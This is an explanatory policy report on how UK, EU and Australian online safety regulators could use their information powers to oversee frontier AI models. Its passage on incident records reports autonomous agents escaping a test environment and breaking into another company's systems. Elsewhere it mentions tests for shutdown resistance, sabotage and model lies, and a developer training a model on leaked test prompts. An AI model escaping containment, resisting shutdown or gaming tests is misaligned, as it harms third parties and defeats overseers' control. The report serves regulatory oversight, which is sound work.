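# Could online safety regulators' information powers be used to oversee frontier AI?

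## The regulators' powers and the information frontier oversight needs

Online safety laws impose duties on internet companies concerning illegal and harmful material on their services. A content regulator is the public body that enforces those duties, and a regulated service is an online service whose provider owes them. Companies know far more about their own systems than outsiders do, so the laws also give content regulators powers to obtain information. Depending on the country, the regulator can demand written answers, order tests, call in outside experts or send inspectors to the company's premises.

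Governments now have a similar problem with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The company that builds one holds most of the evidence about what it can do, what went into it and what has gone wrong with it. If a content regulator wanted that evidence, a new statute could take years, but the regulator already has powers over some very large technology companies, a few of which (Google and Meta, for instance) also build frontier models. How much of the evidence could it get with those powers?

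### Three online safety regimes

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services where users share material with one another, such as social media, forums and dating apps. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for the House of Commons, explains that providers must run systems that protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful material. For crimes classed as priority offences, which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and weapons offences, providers must take active steps rather than wait for complaints. The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, and the government expects the whole Act to be in operation by mid-2027. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to comply, or ask a court to make others block its service.

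Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main supervisor of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users, and member states supervise the rest. According to the Commission's summary, the rules cover the detection, flagging and removal of illegal content, though other laws define what is illegal. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks that their services create. The Commission already uses its investigative powers. Virkkunen (2025), replying on its behalf in *Parliamentary question*, listed formal proceedings, requests for information and orders to retain data. The Commission can investigate without first opening a formal case, according to Article 65 as it appears in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, an unofficial copy of the law.

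Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 took effect in January 2022. The eSafety Commissioner enforces it and is, according to the Department of Finance's *eSafety Commissioner* page, an independent statutory office holder. Much of the Commissioner's work concerns particular items of material, such as bullying of children, intimate images shared without consent, and child abuse or pro-terror content. The Act also goes beyond particular items. Under eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations*, the government expects providers to take reasonable steps to keep Australians safe, including in their use of generative AI, and eSafety can require a provider to report on how it meets those expectations.

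On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which will require platforms to reduce foreseeable harms and write a risk assessment every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The duty also covers providers of AI chatbots (Telecompaper, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*). The September consultation draft would have replaced the Expectations and the existing industry codes, according to the law firm Mallesons' note *Digital duty of care* (2026). If the final Act kept that part of the draft, Australian officials will soon be working with different tools.

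### Four families of power

The powers in these three regimes fall into four types. A transparency notice requires a company to report on its safety measures, and the regulator publishes all or part of the answers. By April 2026, eSafety had issued 27 one-off notices and eight that require repeated reports. A compelled information request demands specified information by a deadline, and the information may or may not be published. The UK version is the information notice, under section 100 or 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. An expert report is prepared by an outsider. Under section 104 of the Act, a skilled person examines matters that Ofcom chooses and reports back, at the company's expense. Audit and inspection powers give people direct access to the company's own systems and records.

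In the UK Act, an "audit" is an examination by people whom Ofcom authorises, while in the Digital Services Act it is a yearly check by an independent firm that the platform hires. The Commission has a separate power of inspection and, according to Prighter's text of the act, can bring auditors and experts of its choosing.

In its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), Ofcom undertakes to use, as a rule, whichever of these powers burdens the company least while still doing the job. In practice, an official therefore starts with a question and has to justify using a more burdensome power. Ofcom also accepts information that companies volunteer, though it generally confirms anything important with a formal demand.

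### How a company makes and uses a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between the units, and the numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave well. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise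 bad ones, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing.

The developers then combine the model with other components. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts models behind a chat interface with web access and content processing. Many systems also have a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. The developers then deploy the system, and monitor and update it for as long as it is in use. The distinction between model and system matters to outside testers because a chatbot's refusal to help with a cyberattack may come from the model or from the filter, and a stolen copy of the model would not include the filter.

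Companies can also deploy a model without releasing it, and they usually use their strongest models internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available to staff from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April, but gave only a small set of cybersecurity partners access.

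The internal version of a model can be riskier than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies often use "helpful-only" models in-house, which they have built to comply with any request. Companies may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot could do. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model could take harmful actions on its own initiative, or that an employee could misuse or steal it. Either could happen without outsiders noticing, because an internal model does not attract the user complaints, press coverage and interest from researchers that a public product does. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, since a regulator needs information to know where to look but can compel that information only if it is already looking. Online safety law focuses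 on services that the public uses, which are more visible than internal models.

### Four kinds of information

An overseer of frontier models needs four kinds of material, and each answers a different question.

Evaluation results indicate what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, but a headline score is not much use by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, says that published information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The official therefore needs to know which version of the model the testers used, whether the filters were on, and how long the testers had. Time matters because a hurried test may miss a dangerous ability. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*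 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), two outside bodies, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A harder question is whether someone who looked inside the model would reach the same conclusion as someone who only watched its behaviour. Answering it requires access to the model's internals, which are its weights and the intermediate values it computes as it runs. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can inspect and change the internals, for instance by training the model further to see what abilities emerge. Charnock and colleagues put grey-box access between the two, where the tester sees some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

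In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors to measure how much deeper access to a model helps. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how far into the model it could see, then scored it on three tasks. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than extra access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access was decisive in catching a developer who had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. Most of the benefit of access in detecting a language model's lies came from the first internal layer the auditor could see, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

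The first two tasks used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had trained for the purpose, and the third used four open-weight language models, all well below the frontier. Still, the results suggest that partial access can be useful to an overseer. An official who cannot get a model's weights might negotiate for more queries or a partial view of the model, and would lose little on some tasks but a lot on others. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

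Training details show what went into the model and what could explain its behaviour. They include the data sources, filtering, post-training methods and safeguard design. For example, a developer may state that it removed dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. A test can show that the model answers biology questions badly, but an official would need the filtering records to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. Charnock and colleagues add that such details help outside testers find blind spots in the developer's own work.

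Incident records show what has gone wrong. They consist of a company's logs, reports and analysis of an event in which a model caused or nearly caused serious harm. In one case, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow.

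Some researchers would ask for more than these four. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes in its list for internal models how the company uses them and who is responsible for them. An official can seek most of this information as they would training details, by asking for documents and explanations.

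### Six questions to ask of any power

A power that seems broad may still fail to produce any of this information, for example because it binds the wrong company or applies too late. The easiest obstacle to overlook is the purpose limit, the rule that a regulator may use a power only for the functions its statute gives it. Ofcom can demand information to carry out its online safety functions or to decide whether to do so, and assessing a model's hacking ability is not obviously one of those functions. To reuse material for a new purpose, Ofcom generally sends a fresh notice or asks for consent.

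| Question | What the official has to establish | Why frontier models make it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the power reach? | Whether it binds only providers of regulated services, or others who hold the information | The developer may not run the service that the public uses |
| For what purpose? | Which statutory function the demand serves | The danger may have nothing to do with content that users see |
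| What can it demand? | Existing documents, new tests, a live demonstration or access to the model | A written answer cannot replace running the model |
| At what moment? | Whether it works before release, during internal use or only after harm | Companies may use a model for months before release |
| How can the regulator check the answer? | Whether it can see raw data, repeat a test or send an expert | The developer designs and runs many of the tests |
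| What protects the material? | Who may see it, where they keep it and what happens if it leaks | Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights |

For comparison, laws written for AI models differ in how much access they give regulators. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the Commission may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and supply confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper found that neither law requires developers to provide the underlying evaluation data or includes an independent way to verify what they submit.

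## Checking whether the company, the model and the purpose are covered

Before drafting questions, an official has to check that Ofcom may question the company for the intended purpose. Under the UK Act, Ofcom can question almost anyone who holds relevant information, but only for its online safety work. Its more intrusive powers apply to far fewer companies.

### Whom Ofcom can address

Section 100(5) of the Online Safety Act lists who can receive an ordinary information notice from Ofcom. The list includes providers of regulated services and, as Ofcom explains it, any person who appears to have the information or to be able to generate or obtain it. A developer can therefore receive a notice without running a regulated service. If a company closes its service, Ofcom can still ask about the period when the service was running.

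Some of the other powers also cover two kinds of linked business. An ancillary service helps a regulated service operate, for example by handling its payments or advertising. An access facility, such as an internet provider or an app store, can control whether people reach the service. Ofcom's guidance includes a table of who must comply with each power, and the main entries are as follows.

| Power | Provider of a regulated service | Ancillary service or access facility | Anyone else who holds the information |
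|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice (section 100) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote viewing (section 100(3)) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information notice about a child who has died (section 101) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skilled person's report (section 104) | Yes | No | No |
| Audit by people Ofcom authorises (Schedule 12) | Yes | No | No |
| Entry and inspection (Schedule 12) | Yes, at premises used for the service | No | No |

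Remote viewing means watching a system or a test live from another location, for example by screen-sharing. Ofcom can also interview certain people, but only if they are connected to a regulated service.

Powers that would reveal more about a model apply to fewer companies, and even those companies may be only partly covered. For example, Ofcom could order an audit of Google because Google provides a regulated search service. But Ofcom's power of entry covers premises that the provider uses in connection with the regulated service, so it may not extend to a building where a separate team trains models.

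### The purpose limit

Section 100(1) lets Ofcom demand information even when it is only deciding whether to use its online safety functions. Ofcom can therefore demand information before it knows whether a company has broken a rule, and arguably before it knows whether the company's service falls within the Act.

The functions are narrower. Ofcom describes the relevant objective as protecting citizens, through providers' systems and processes, from harm presented by content on regulated services. A demand for information about an AI model therefore needs some connection to content and to a regulated service. The notice must state its purpose, and section 100(4) requires the demand to be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information. Ofcom considers how much the work would cost the company, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how reliable the evidence has to be. It cannot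 demand legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's confidential advice.

The High Court examined these limits in October 2026, in a case that Meta, TikTok and X brought against Ofcom. In February, Ofcom had asked the three companies for six kinds of information, including user numbers, content moderation data and the number of appeals by UK users against moderation decisions. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the companies mainly argued that Ofcom was using information notices to get round the Act's separate regime for transparency reports, which covers less information and could not have started until June 2026. The court thought this argument too weak to go to a full hearing. Transparency reports are meant to inform the public, whereas Ofcom wanted this information for its own use and might not be able to publish it lawfully.

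The court also rejected the complaint that the notices were disproportionate. X had called its notice the most burdensome that any regulator had ever sent it and put the cost in the millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). TikTok said Ofcom had wanted an in-house database since at least late 2024 and had found a legal justification afterwards. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have been keen to get the information all along, but found it sufficient that Ofcom had consulted the companies and kept an open mind about whether to issue the notices.

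This helps an official who suspects that AI test results would be useful but cannot yet say exactly what they will show. But it is less helpful than it looks for overseeing frontier models. Nobody disputed that the three companies fell within section 100(5), so the court did not have to consider how far "anyone else" extends. The information also concerned content moderation, which is central to Ofcom's work.

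A developer could also use the judgment against Ofcom. Administrative Court Blog reports that the court accepted that a public body cannot use a general power to avoid the safeguards attached to a more specific one. Ofcom might, for example, send an ordinary notice requiring a developer outside the regulated sector to demonstrate its model live on a shared screen. The developer could object that Parliament created a specific power for remote viewing and limited it to regulated services and their linked businesses. Ofcom won against Meta because transparency reports and information notices serve different purposes. That reply would be harder to make here, because ordinary notices and remote viewing both collect information for Ofcom's own use.

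The purpose limit makes some tests of a model easier to justify than others. A test of whether a chatbot will help someone buy an illegal gun is clearly connected to the Act, because weapons offences are priority offences. So is a test of whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material. On a service where users share content, the provider must also manage the risk that people will use the service to commit priority offences, so the regulator can ask about conduct as well as individual posts. Tests of whether a model can discover unknown flaws in software, resist being shut down or sabotage its developer's research are central to frontier oversight, but they are much harder to connect to the Act, because a model could do badly on all of them without any user encountering illegal content.

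Ofcom takes a fairly broad view of its own needs. Its guidance mentions monitoring market developments and considering the case for regulation among the reasons for compelling information. An official could rely on this to ask developers about a new kind of AI product before deciding how to respond to it. But the guidance cannot extend Ofcom's powers beyond the Act, so the inquiry would still have to concern online safety as the Act defines it.

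### Grok inside X

The Grok case shows how the powers apply when a chatbot is part of a social network. Grok is the name of both a family of models and a chatbot from xAI. The chatbot has an account on X, where people used it to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. X is a user-to-user service, the Act's term for a service where people share content with each other. Ofcom treats AI-generated material that users share there the same way as material made by people.

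Ofcom moved quickly at the start. It contacted X on 5 January 2026, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent legally binding information requests the following week (Ofcom, 2026). It has also done some of the work without relying on X for answers. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would study X and Grok through Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. Ofcom called this a "behavioural audit", but it was not an audit under Schedule 12. The researchers used the product from the outside, with black-box access at most.

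The investigation was still open at Ofcom's last update, on 14 October 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the regulator has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also been examining whether X protected children from pornography, and had discovered that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach age-gated material. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision on the rest, and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

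The subject of Ofcom's investigation matters for frontier oversight because it affects which test results are relevant. The remaining duties concern how X assessed the risk of illegal content and what systems it had for dealing with that content. Ofcom can reasonably ask whether Grok was tested for undressing people in photographs before X made the feature available, and what the tests found. Tests of Grok's ability to write malicious software have no similar bearing on the case, even though the same developer may hold both sets of results.

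A regulator with a different function can ask different questions about the same model. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. According to Ofcom, the investigation covers Grok's development as well as its deployment, including whether the companies processed personal data lawfully. A British regulator can therefore examine training in this case, but only to protect the people whose data the companies used.

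### A standalone chatbot

xAI also offers Grok as a separate service, and here Ofcom reached the edge of the Act. Its guidance, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), identifies three features that can bring a chatbot into scope: letting users interact with one another, searching more than one website or database, and being able to generate pornography. A chatbot with none of them is outside the Act altogether.

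Small differences in design can therefore determine whether the Act covers a chatbot. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives several examples. A service is a user-to-user service if it lets several people talk to the same chatbot in a group chat, or if it has a library where users publish their own chatbots. A tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums is a search service. These features have little to do with how capable or dangerous the underlying model is. A developer could take its most powerful chatbot out of the Act's scope by removing web search and sharing, while a weak chatbot with a group chat would still be covered.

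Even when a chatbot is within scope, the duties on illegal content do not cover everything it produces. Ofcom explained in its February update that these duties apply to material that users share with each other or encounter through search results. They do not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person in a private conversation without searching the internet. Ofcom therefore could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images, although those images could be just as unlawful as the ones on X. It could still consider a case about pornography, because services that publish pornography must use effective age checks. It was deciding whether to open such a case against xAI.

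Ofcom said that it could not investigate one kind of harm on one service, but in the same statement it said that it was continuing to demand answers from xAI. Digital Policy Alert therefore goes too far in summarising this episode as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. xAI had been replying since January, and Ofcom received its first response three days before opening the case against X.

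Two arguments would support a formal notice to the provider of a standalone chatbot. The simpler one is that Ofcom needs to know whether the chatbot can search, share or generate pornography to decide whether it has any functions to exercise. That would justify questions about the product's features, but not further questions once the answers showed that the service was out of scope. The second is that if people make illegal images with a standalone tool and post them on a social network, the images become regulated content on that network, as Ofcom's 2024 letter makes clear. Ofcom could ask the tool's developer how the images were made, to judge whether the social network's defences were adequate. This seems a sound use of section 100 and would even cover some test results, but the investigation would be into the social network, not the chatbot.

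It is also uncertain whether the best-known products are covered. Mark Bunting, an Ofcom official, has said that the regulator decides case by case, and the regulatory news service MLex reports that Ofcom accepts that chatbots such as ChatGPT are in a grey area. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that, during the Grok affair, the UK Technology Secretary wrote that not all chatbots were covered and that officials were looking for a remedy. Ministers have since gained a power to bring more AI services into the Act.

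### A developer that supplies a regulated service

Many companies build products on another company's model. For example, a dating app might use one to write opening messages. The app is a regulated service, so its provider owes the online safety duties. The model's developer owes none of them, although it has much of the information that would explain the model's behaviour.

Ofcom can send the developer an information notice because it appears to hold relevant information. If the model has been writing fraudulent messages, Ofcom could ask about its safeguards and known weaknesses to help supervise the app. But Ofcom could not order the developer to accept an audit or admit inspectors. It could appoint a skilled person to examine the app, but the app's provider could hand over only what it had, which would not normally include the weights or training records if it rents access to the model.

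Ofcom might be able to reach a model's developer by treating it as the provider of an ancillary service, which the Act defines broadly as one that directly or indirectly facilitates the provision of a regulated service or part of it. The Act's examples include payment and advertising services, but the definition seems to fit a company whose model runs one of an app's main features. If a court agreed, Ofcom could require remote viewing from the developer. The developer would argue that Parliament had in mind businesses that could put pressure on a platform by withdrawing from it, since the same definition supports the court orders that tell payment firms and advertisers to do so. But a model supplier could withdraw too. The question is unsettled, and even on the wider reading, the powers of audit and inspection would apply only to the app.

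Corporate structure can make the problem easier. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) described X as a subsidiary of xAI. A regulated service owned by its model's developer will find it harder to claim ignorance than the dating app would. But the service provider and the model developer may still be separate legal persons, and the official has to address the right one.

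### A model used only inside its developer

Suppose a company has finished training a model and uses it in-house to write code and run experiments. Ofcom can still address a notice to the company, because section 100(5) does not depend on whether a product is public. But it lacks a purpose for the notice, because the model has no outside users and nobody encounters its output on a regulated service. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the harm was serious, but Ofcom would have struggled to justify a notice about the incident because the harm did not come from content that users encountered online.

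Ofcom could, however, ask about the model once the company prepares to put it into a regulated service. The Act requires a provider to carry out a further risk assessment before making any significant change to the design or operation of its service. If Google were about to install a new model in its search engine, Ofcom could ask before launch for that assessment and the tests behind it. Ofcom could also question a company that used an unreleased model to moderate posts on its own platform, because the model would already be part of the systems that Ofcom supervises.

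In both situations, the official would learn about only one use of the model. The tests would cover either the version intended for the search engine, with its filters on, or the model's accuracy as a moderator. They would not have to cover the helpful-only version that engineers use, or what that version can do with access to the company's code.

### The same cases in the EU and Australia

The Digital Services Act gives a similar result for Grok inside X. The Commission has designated X as a very large platform, and it opened its own investigation on 26 January 2026. The Commission must formally designate a service before its strictest rules apply, even if the service has passed the threshold of 45 million users. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider.

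A standalone chatbot is an awkward fit for the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates search engines and services that transmit or store information supplied by their users, because a chatbot composes its own answers. A chatbot with live web search fits much better, since the Act's definition of a search engine covers results in any format. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it. If the Commission designated only the search feature, there would be a further question about how much of the chatbot the designation covered. A chatbot without web search might have just as many users and still not be a service the Commission could designate.

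EU law gives the regulator more power than British law does over a developer that supplies a platform. Article 67 allows the Commission to request information from other businesses that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, and Article 69 allows it to inspect their premises. Ofcom has no equivalent power of inspection. The Commission still needs to suspect an infringement by a designated service, so it cannot use these powers on an unreleased model unless the model has some connection to such a service. As in the UK, the best opportunity comes shortly before launch, because very large platforms must assess risks before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

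Of the three, Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 covers standalone chatbots most easily. Its residual category, the "designated internet service", includes most websites and apps that are not social networks or messaging services, so a chatbot can be covered without offering search or sharing. An industry standard in force since December 2024 sets specific rules for generative AI services that could produce the most serious kinds of illegal material, and for platforms that distribute models. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 add protections for children who use AI companions, and eSafety has already sent notices to several AI companion companies. The new Digital Duty of Care Act may replace these codes.

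These rules still apply to services that people in Australia can use. A developer that only sells its model to other businesses is harder to reach than the company that offers it to the public, and a developer that keeps its model for internal use is harder still. The Australian categories cover standalone chatbots but do not make internal models any easier to reach.

### The EU AI Act before release

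The EU AI Act applies to models as well as to the products built on them, so an official does not have to find a platform first. But Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point. The AI Office's power to evaluate models covers only general-purpose ones, so a developer could argue that the Office cannot evaluate its internal model because it is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act.

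The size of the gap depends on what "research and development" means. On a strict reading, a company could use a model in-house indefinitely without owing any duties. Recital 97 suggests a narrower exemption, under which the duties should not apply to a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and when people's rights are not affected. This implies that some internal uses do count. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products could well be essential to them, while one that engineers use only for safety experiments probably would not be. A developer would reply that a recital helps to interpret the law but cannot override its articles, and that the definition contains no such condition.

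The strict reading is hard to sustain in full because other provisions impose duties on development, and it would be odd to then exempt all development from them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the condition for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. According to Recital 112, developers can know this before training ends because they plan their computing in advance. Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess risks from development as well as from release and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pre-training run.

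The most plausible way to reconcile these provisions is to make the developer's duties depend on its intentions. A developer that intends to release the model in the EU has duties while it is still training and testing. One that intends to keep the model in-house permanently may well be exempt under the definition, unless its internal use is of the kind Recital 97 describes. This is an uncomfortable result, since a developer might withhold a model precisely because it is dangerous.

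The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, narrows the gap through voluntary commitments. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They also agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development and to give the AI Office their safety framework within weeks of notifying it about a model. An official can therefore learn how a signatory plans to test a model, and what would make it stop, while the model is still in development. The detailed report on the model is due only around the time of release, and a signatory might not submit one for a model it never releases. Meta declined to sign the Code and has made none of these commitments.

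## Demanding documents, training details and evaluation results

Once an official has established that Ofcom may question a company, the easiest evidence to obtain is what the company already has to publish. Ofcom undertakes to use existing sources where it can before demanding new information. But companies write their published answers for the public, so Ofcom has to obtain most of the detail that matters for a frontier model through confidential demands.

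### What companies must publish

In the UK, section 77 of the Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to send transparency notices to providers of "categorised" services, which are mostly large and are listed on a public register. Ofcom's July 2026 *Register of categorised services* includes Google Search, YouTube, Bing and X. It also includes ChatGPT Search, the web search feature inside OpenAI's chatbot, because more than seven million people in the UK use it each month. In a footnote, Ofcom says it has not found that the extra duties on categorised services cover everything ChatGPT does. Neither Anthropic's Claude nor Google's Gemini chatbot is on the register.

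The notice specifies the report's contents, format, and submission and publication dates, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Transparency reporting*. Ofcom chooses the contents from a list in Schedule 8 to the Act, which includes how common illegal material is on the service and how the provider deals with it. SCL's *Ofcom updates on implementation timetable for Online Safety Act 2023* gives summer 2027 as the deadline for the first reports. An official could eventually learn from a report how often ChatGPT Search returns illegal material, but not whether the underlying model can break into a computer network.

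The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to publish transparency reports twice a year, covering the material they removed, their moderation staff and the error rates of their automated tools. The same companies must publish their yearly risk assessments and the reports of the independent firms that audit them. They may remove confidential passages from the public versions but must give the Commission the full text. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet these requirements, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

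Australia's regulator, eSafety, has more freedom to choose its questions. Its *Responses to transparency notices* explains that section 49 of the country's Online Safety Act lets it require reports at regular intervals, while section 56 lets it require one-off reports. eSafety has already used section 56 to ask AI companies about their training data and testing.

### Questions to four AI companion companies

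On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent one-off notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. It asked how they had protected children between July and September. eSafety's March 2026 report, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, shows that some questions went well beyond moderation. eSafety asked which models each company used, who had made them, and how the company kept illegal and harmful material out of training data. It also asked for the error rate of each safety tool and whether the company had red-teamed its models, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make them misbehave.

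The companies' answers revealed serious gaps. None of the four had a robust age check. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when a prompt mentioned self-harm. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, although Nomi had only seven employees. Both had red-teamed only some of their models. Chub AI did not check its models' outputs for child abuse material, self-harm or pornography, and relied instead on choosing models it thought were less likely to produce adult content.

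The companies could often say little about how their models were trained. Chub AI used only models that members of open-source communities had adapted, so it could describe its own later training but not the original data. Nomi did no pre-training. Character.AI told eSafety that other companies had already cleaned the data behind some of its models, and Chai relied on an outside partner to host one model and run its safeguards. To get the original training records, an official would have to send a separate demand to whoever trained the model.

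The companies also disclosed very little about error rates. Chub AI had no figures, and Nomi had stopped recording them. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low, while Character.AI said its methods did not translate into such a measure. eSafety ran no technical tests, and its report does not comment on how well the tools worked. It also asked only about models in production, so the companies did not have to describe any they were still testing.

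All four companies made changes. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed open-ended chat for under-18s. Chai ended free access in Australia, began redirecting some harmful prompts and improved its system for user reports. Nomi improved its detection of child abuse and self-harm material and promised further age checks. Chub AI blocked all Australian users. eSafety welcomed these changes.

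It is hard to tell how much the notices contributed. Chub AI withdrew on 1 October, two weeks before the formal notices, although eSafety was already in contact with it. eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026) says the regulator sent Chub AI a notice anyway because the company might return. Chai reported that it had ended free access as of 8 March 2026, the day before enforceable codes on age-restricted material took effect. The codes may have been a stronger incentive than the notices.

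These were also small companies. eSafety had earlier sent X a notice asking what measures Grok had to prevent pro-terror material. X challenged the notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal, which sent the decision back to eSafety. A frontier developer with a large legal department might also challenge a notice.

### An information notice from draft to answer

Developers will not publish everything an overseer needs, and some of it would be dangerous to publish. Ofcom uses an information notice under section 100 of the Act to get confidential answers. For example, it could ask the provider of a search service how it tested whether its model would help someone plan a terrorist attack. The question has a clear purpose under the Act because terrorism offences are priority offences.

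Someone with authority from Ofcom's Board, usually a project director, decides whether to send the notice. A central team called the Information Registry manages the process. According to Ofcom, the company normally receives a draft first and has time to comment. The draft is useful for technical subjects because the company's engineers can point out ambiguous terms or results they record in another form. Ofcom may skip the draft if, for example, it fears that the company will destroy documents.

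Under section 102 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the final notice must state its purpose, the information required, the form of the answer, the deadline and the consequences of not complying. Ofcom can require answers at regular intervals, so it could use one notice to request updated test results every quarter. The notice can also cover documents held abroad, which matters because most frontier developers are American.

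The company then has a legal duty to comply and to answer accurately in all material respects. Ofcom expects it to search every system where the information might be, answer each part of each question and explain anything missing. A senior manager should sign off the response. The company cannot withhold material just because it is confidential, but it can mark the confidential parts and give reasons.

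If an answer is unclear, Ofcom can send clarification questions, which have the same legal force as the original notice. Under section 102(7), it can also require the person who produces a document, or a current or former officer of the company, to explain it. For example, if Ofcom receives a spreadsheet of unexplained scores, it can require one of these people to explain what they mean.

### Ordering a company to run a test

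Ofcom can require a company to create information that does not already exist. Section 100(2) covers information that a company has to "obtain or generate", and Ofcom reads this as a power to order tests. The Act does not state that power outright, but Ofcom infers it from section 100(3), which refers to tests of a kind required under the general power.

Ofcom sets the test's parameters, usually after discussing them with the company. It can supply its own test dataset, or specify criteria for one that the company assembles from its service. The company's employees run the test, if possible on a separate test system so that users are not affected. Ofcom can order them to repeat it later, for instance to see whether a fix has worked. In some cases, it can also watch the test remotely.

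For the search service, Ofcom could write 200 requests for practical help with an attack and require the provider to put each one to the model 50 times. A developer that saw the requests early could train the model to refuse those particular ones, so Ofcom would have to time their release carefully. It expects to send datasets through a secure system before the test and may protect them with a password, which it could withhold until the test began.

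Section 100(5) probably extends this power to a developer that only supplies a regulated service. The developer might object that Ofcom's guidance describes tests of systems "used by the service", and that its general model is broader than that. Ofcom would have a stronger case if it ordered a test of the version the service uses, though the purpose limit would still apply.

### The Commission's two sets of powers

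The European Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it can choose between two sets of information powers.

Article 40(1) of the Digital Services Act entitles the Commission to the data it needs to monitor whether a designated platform or search engine complies. Article 40(3) also requires the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of the service's algorithmic systems. This helps an official who does not yet know which tests a company has run, because the company has to explain its testing in general. But the Commission may use the data only to check compliance with the Act.

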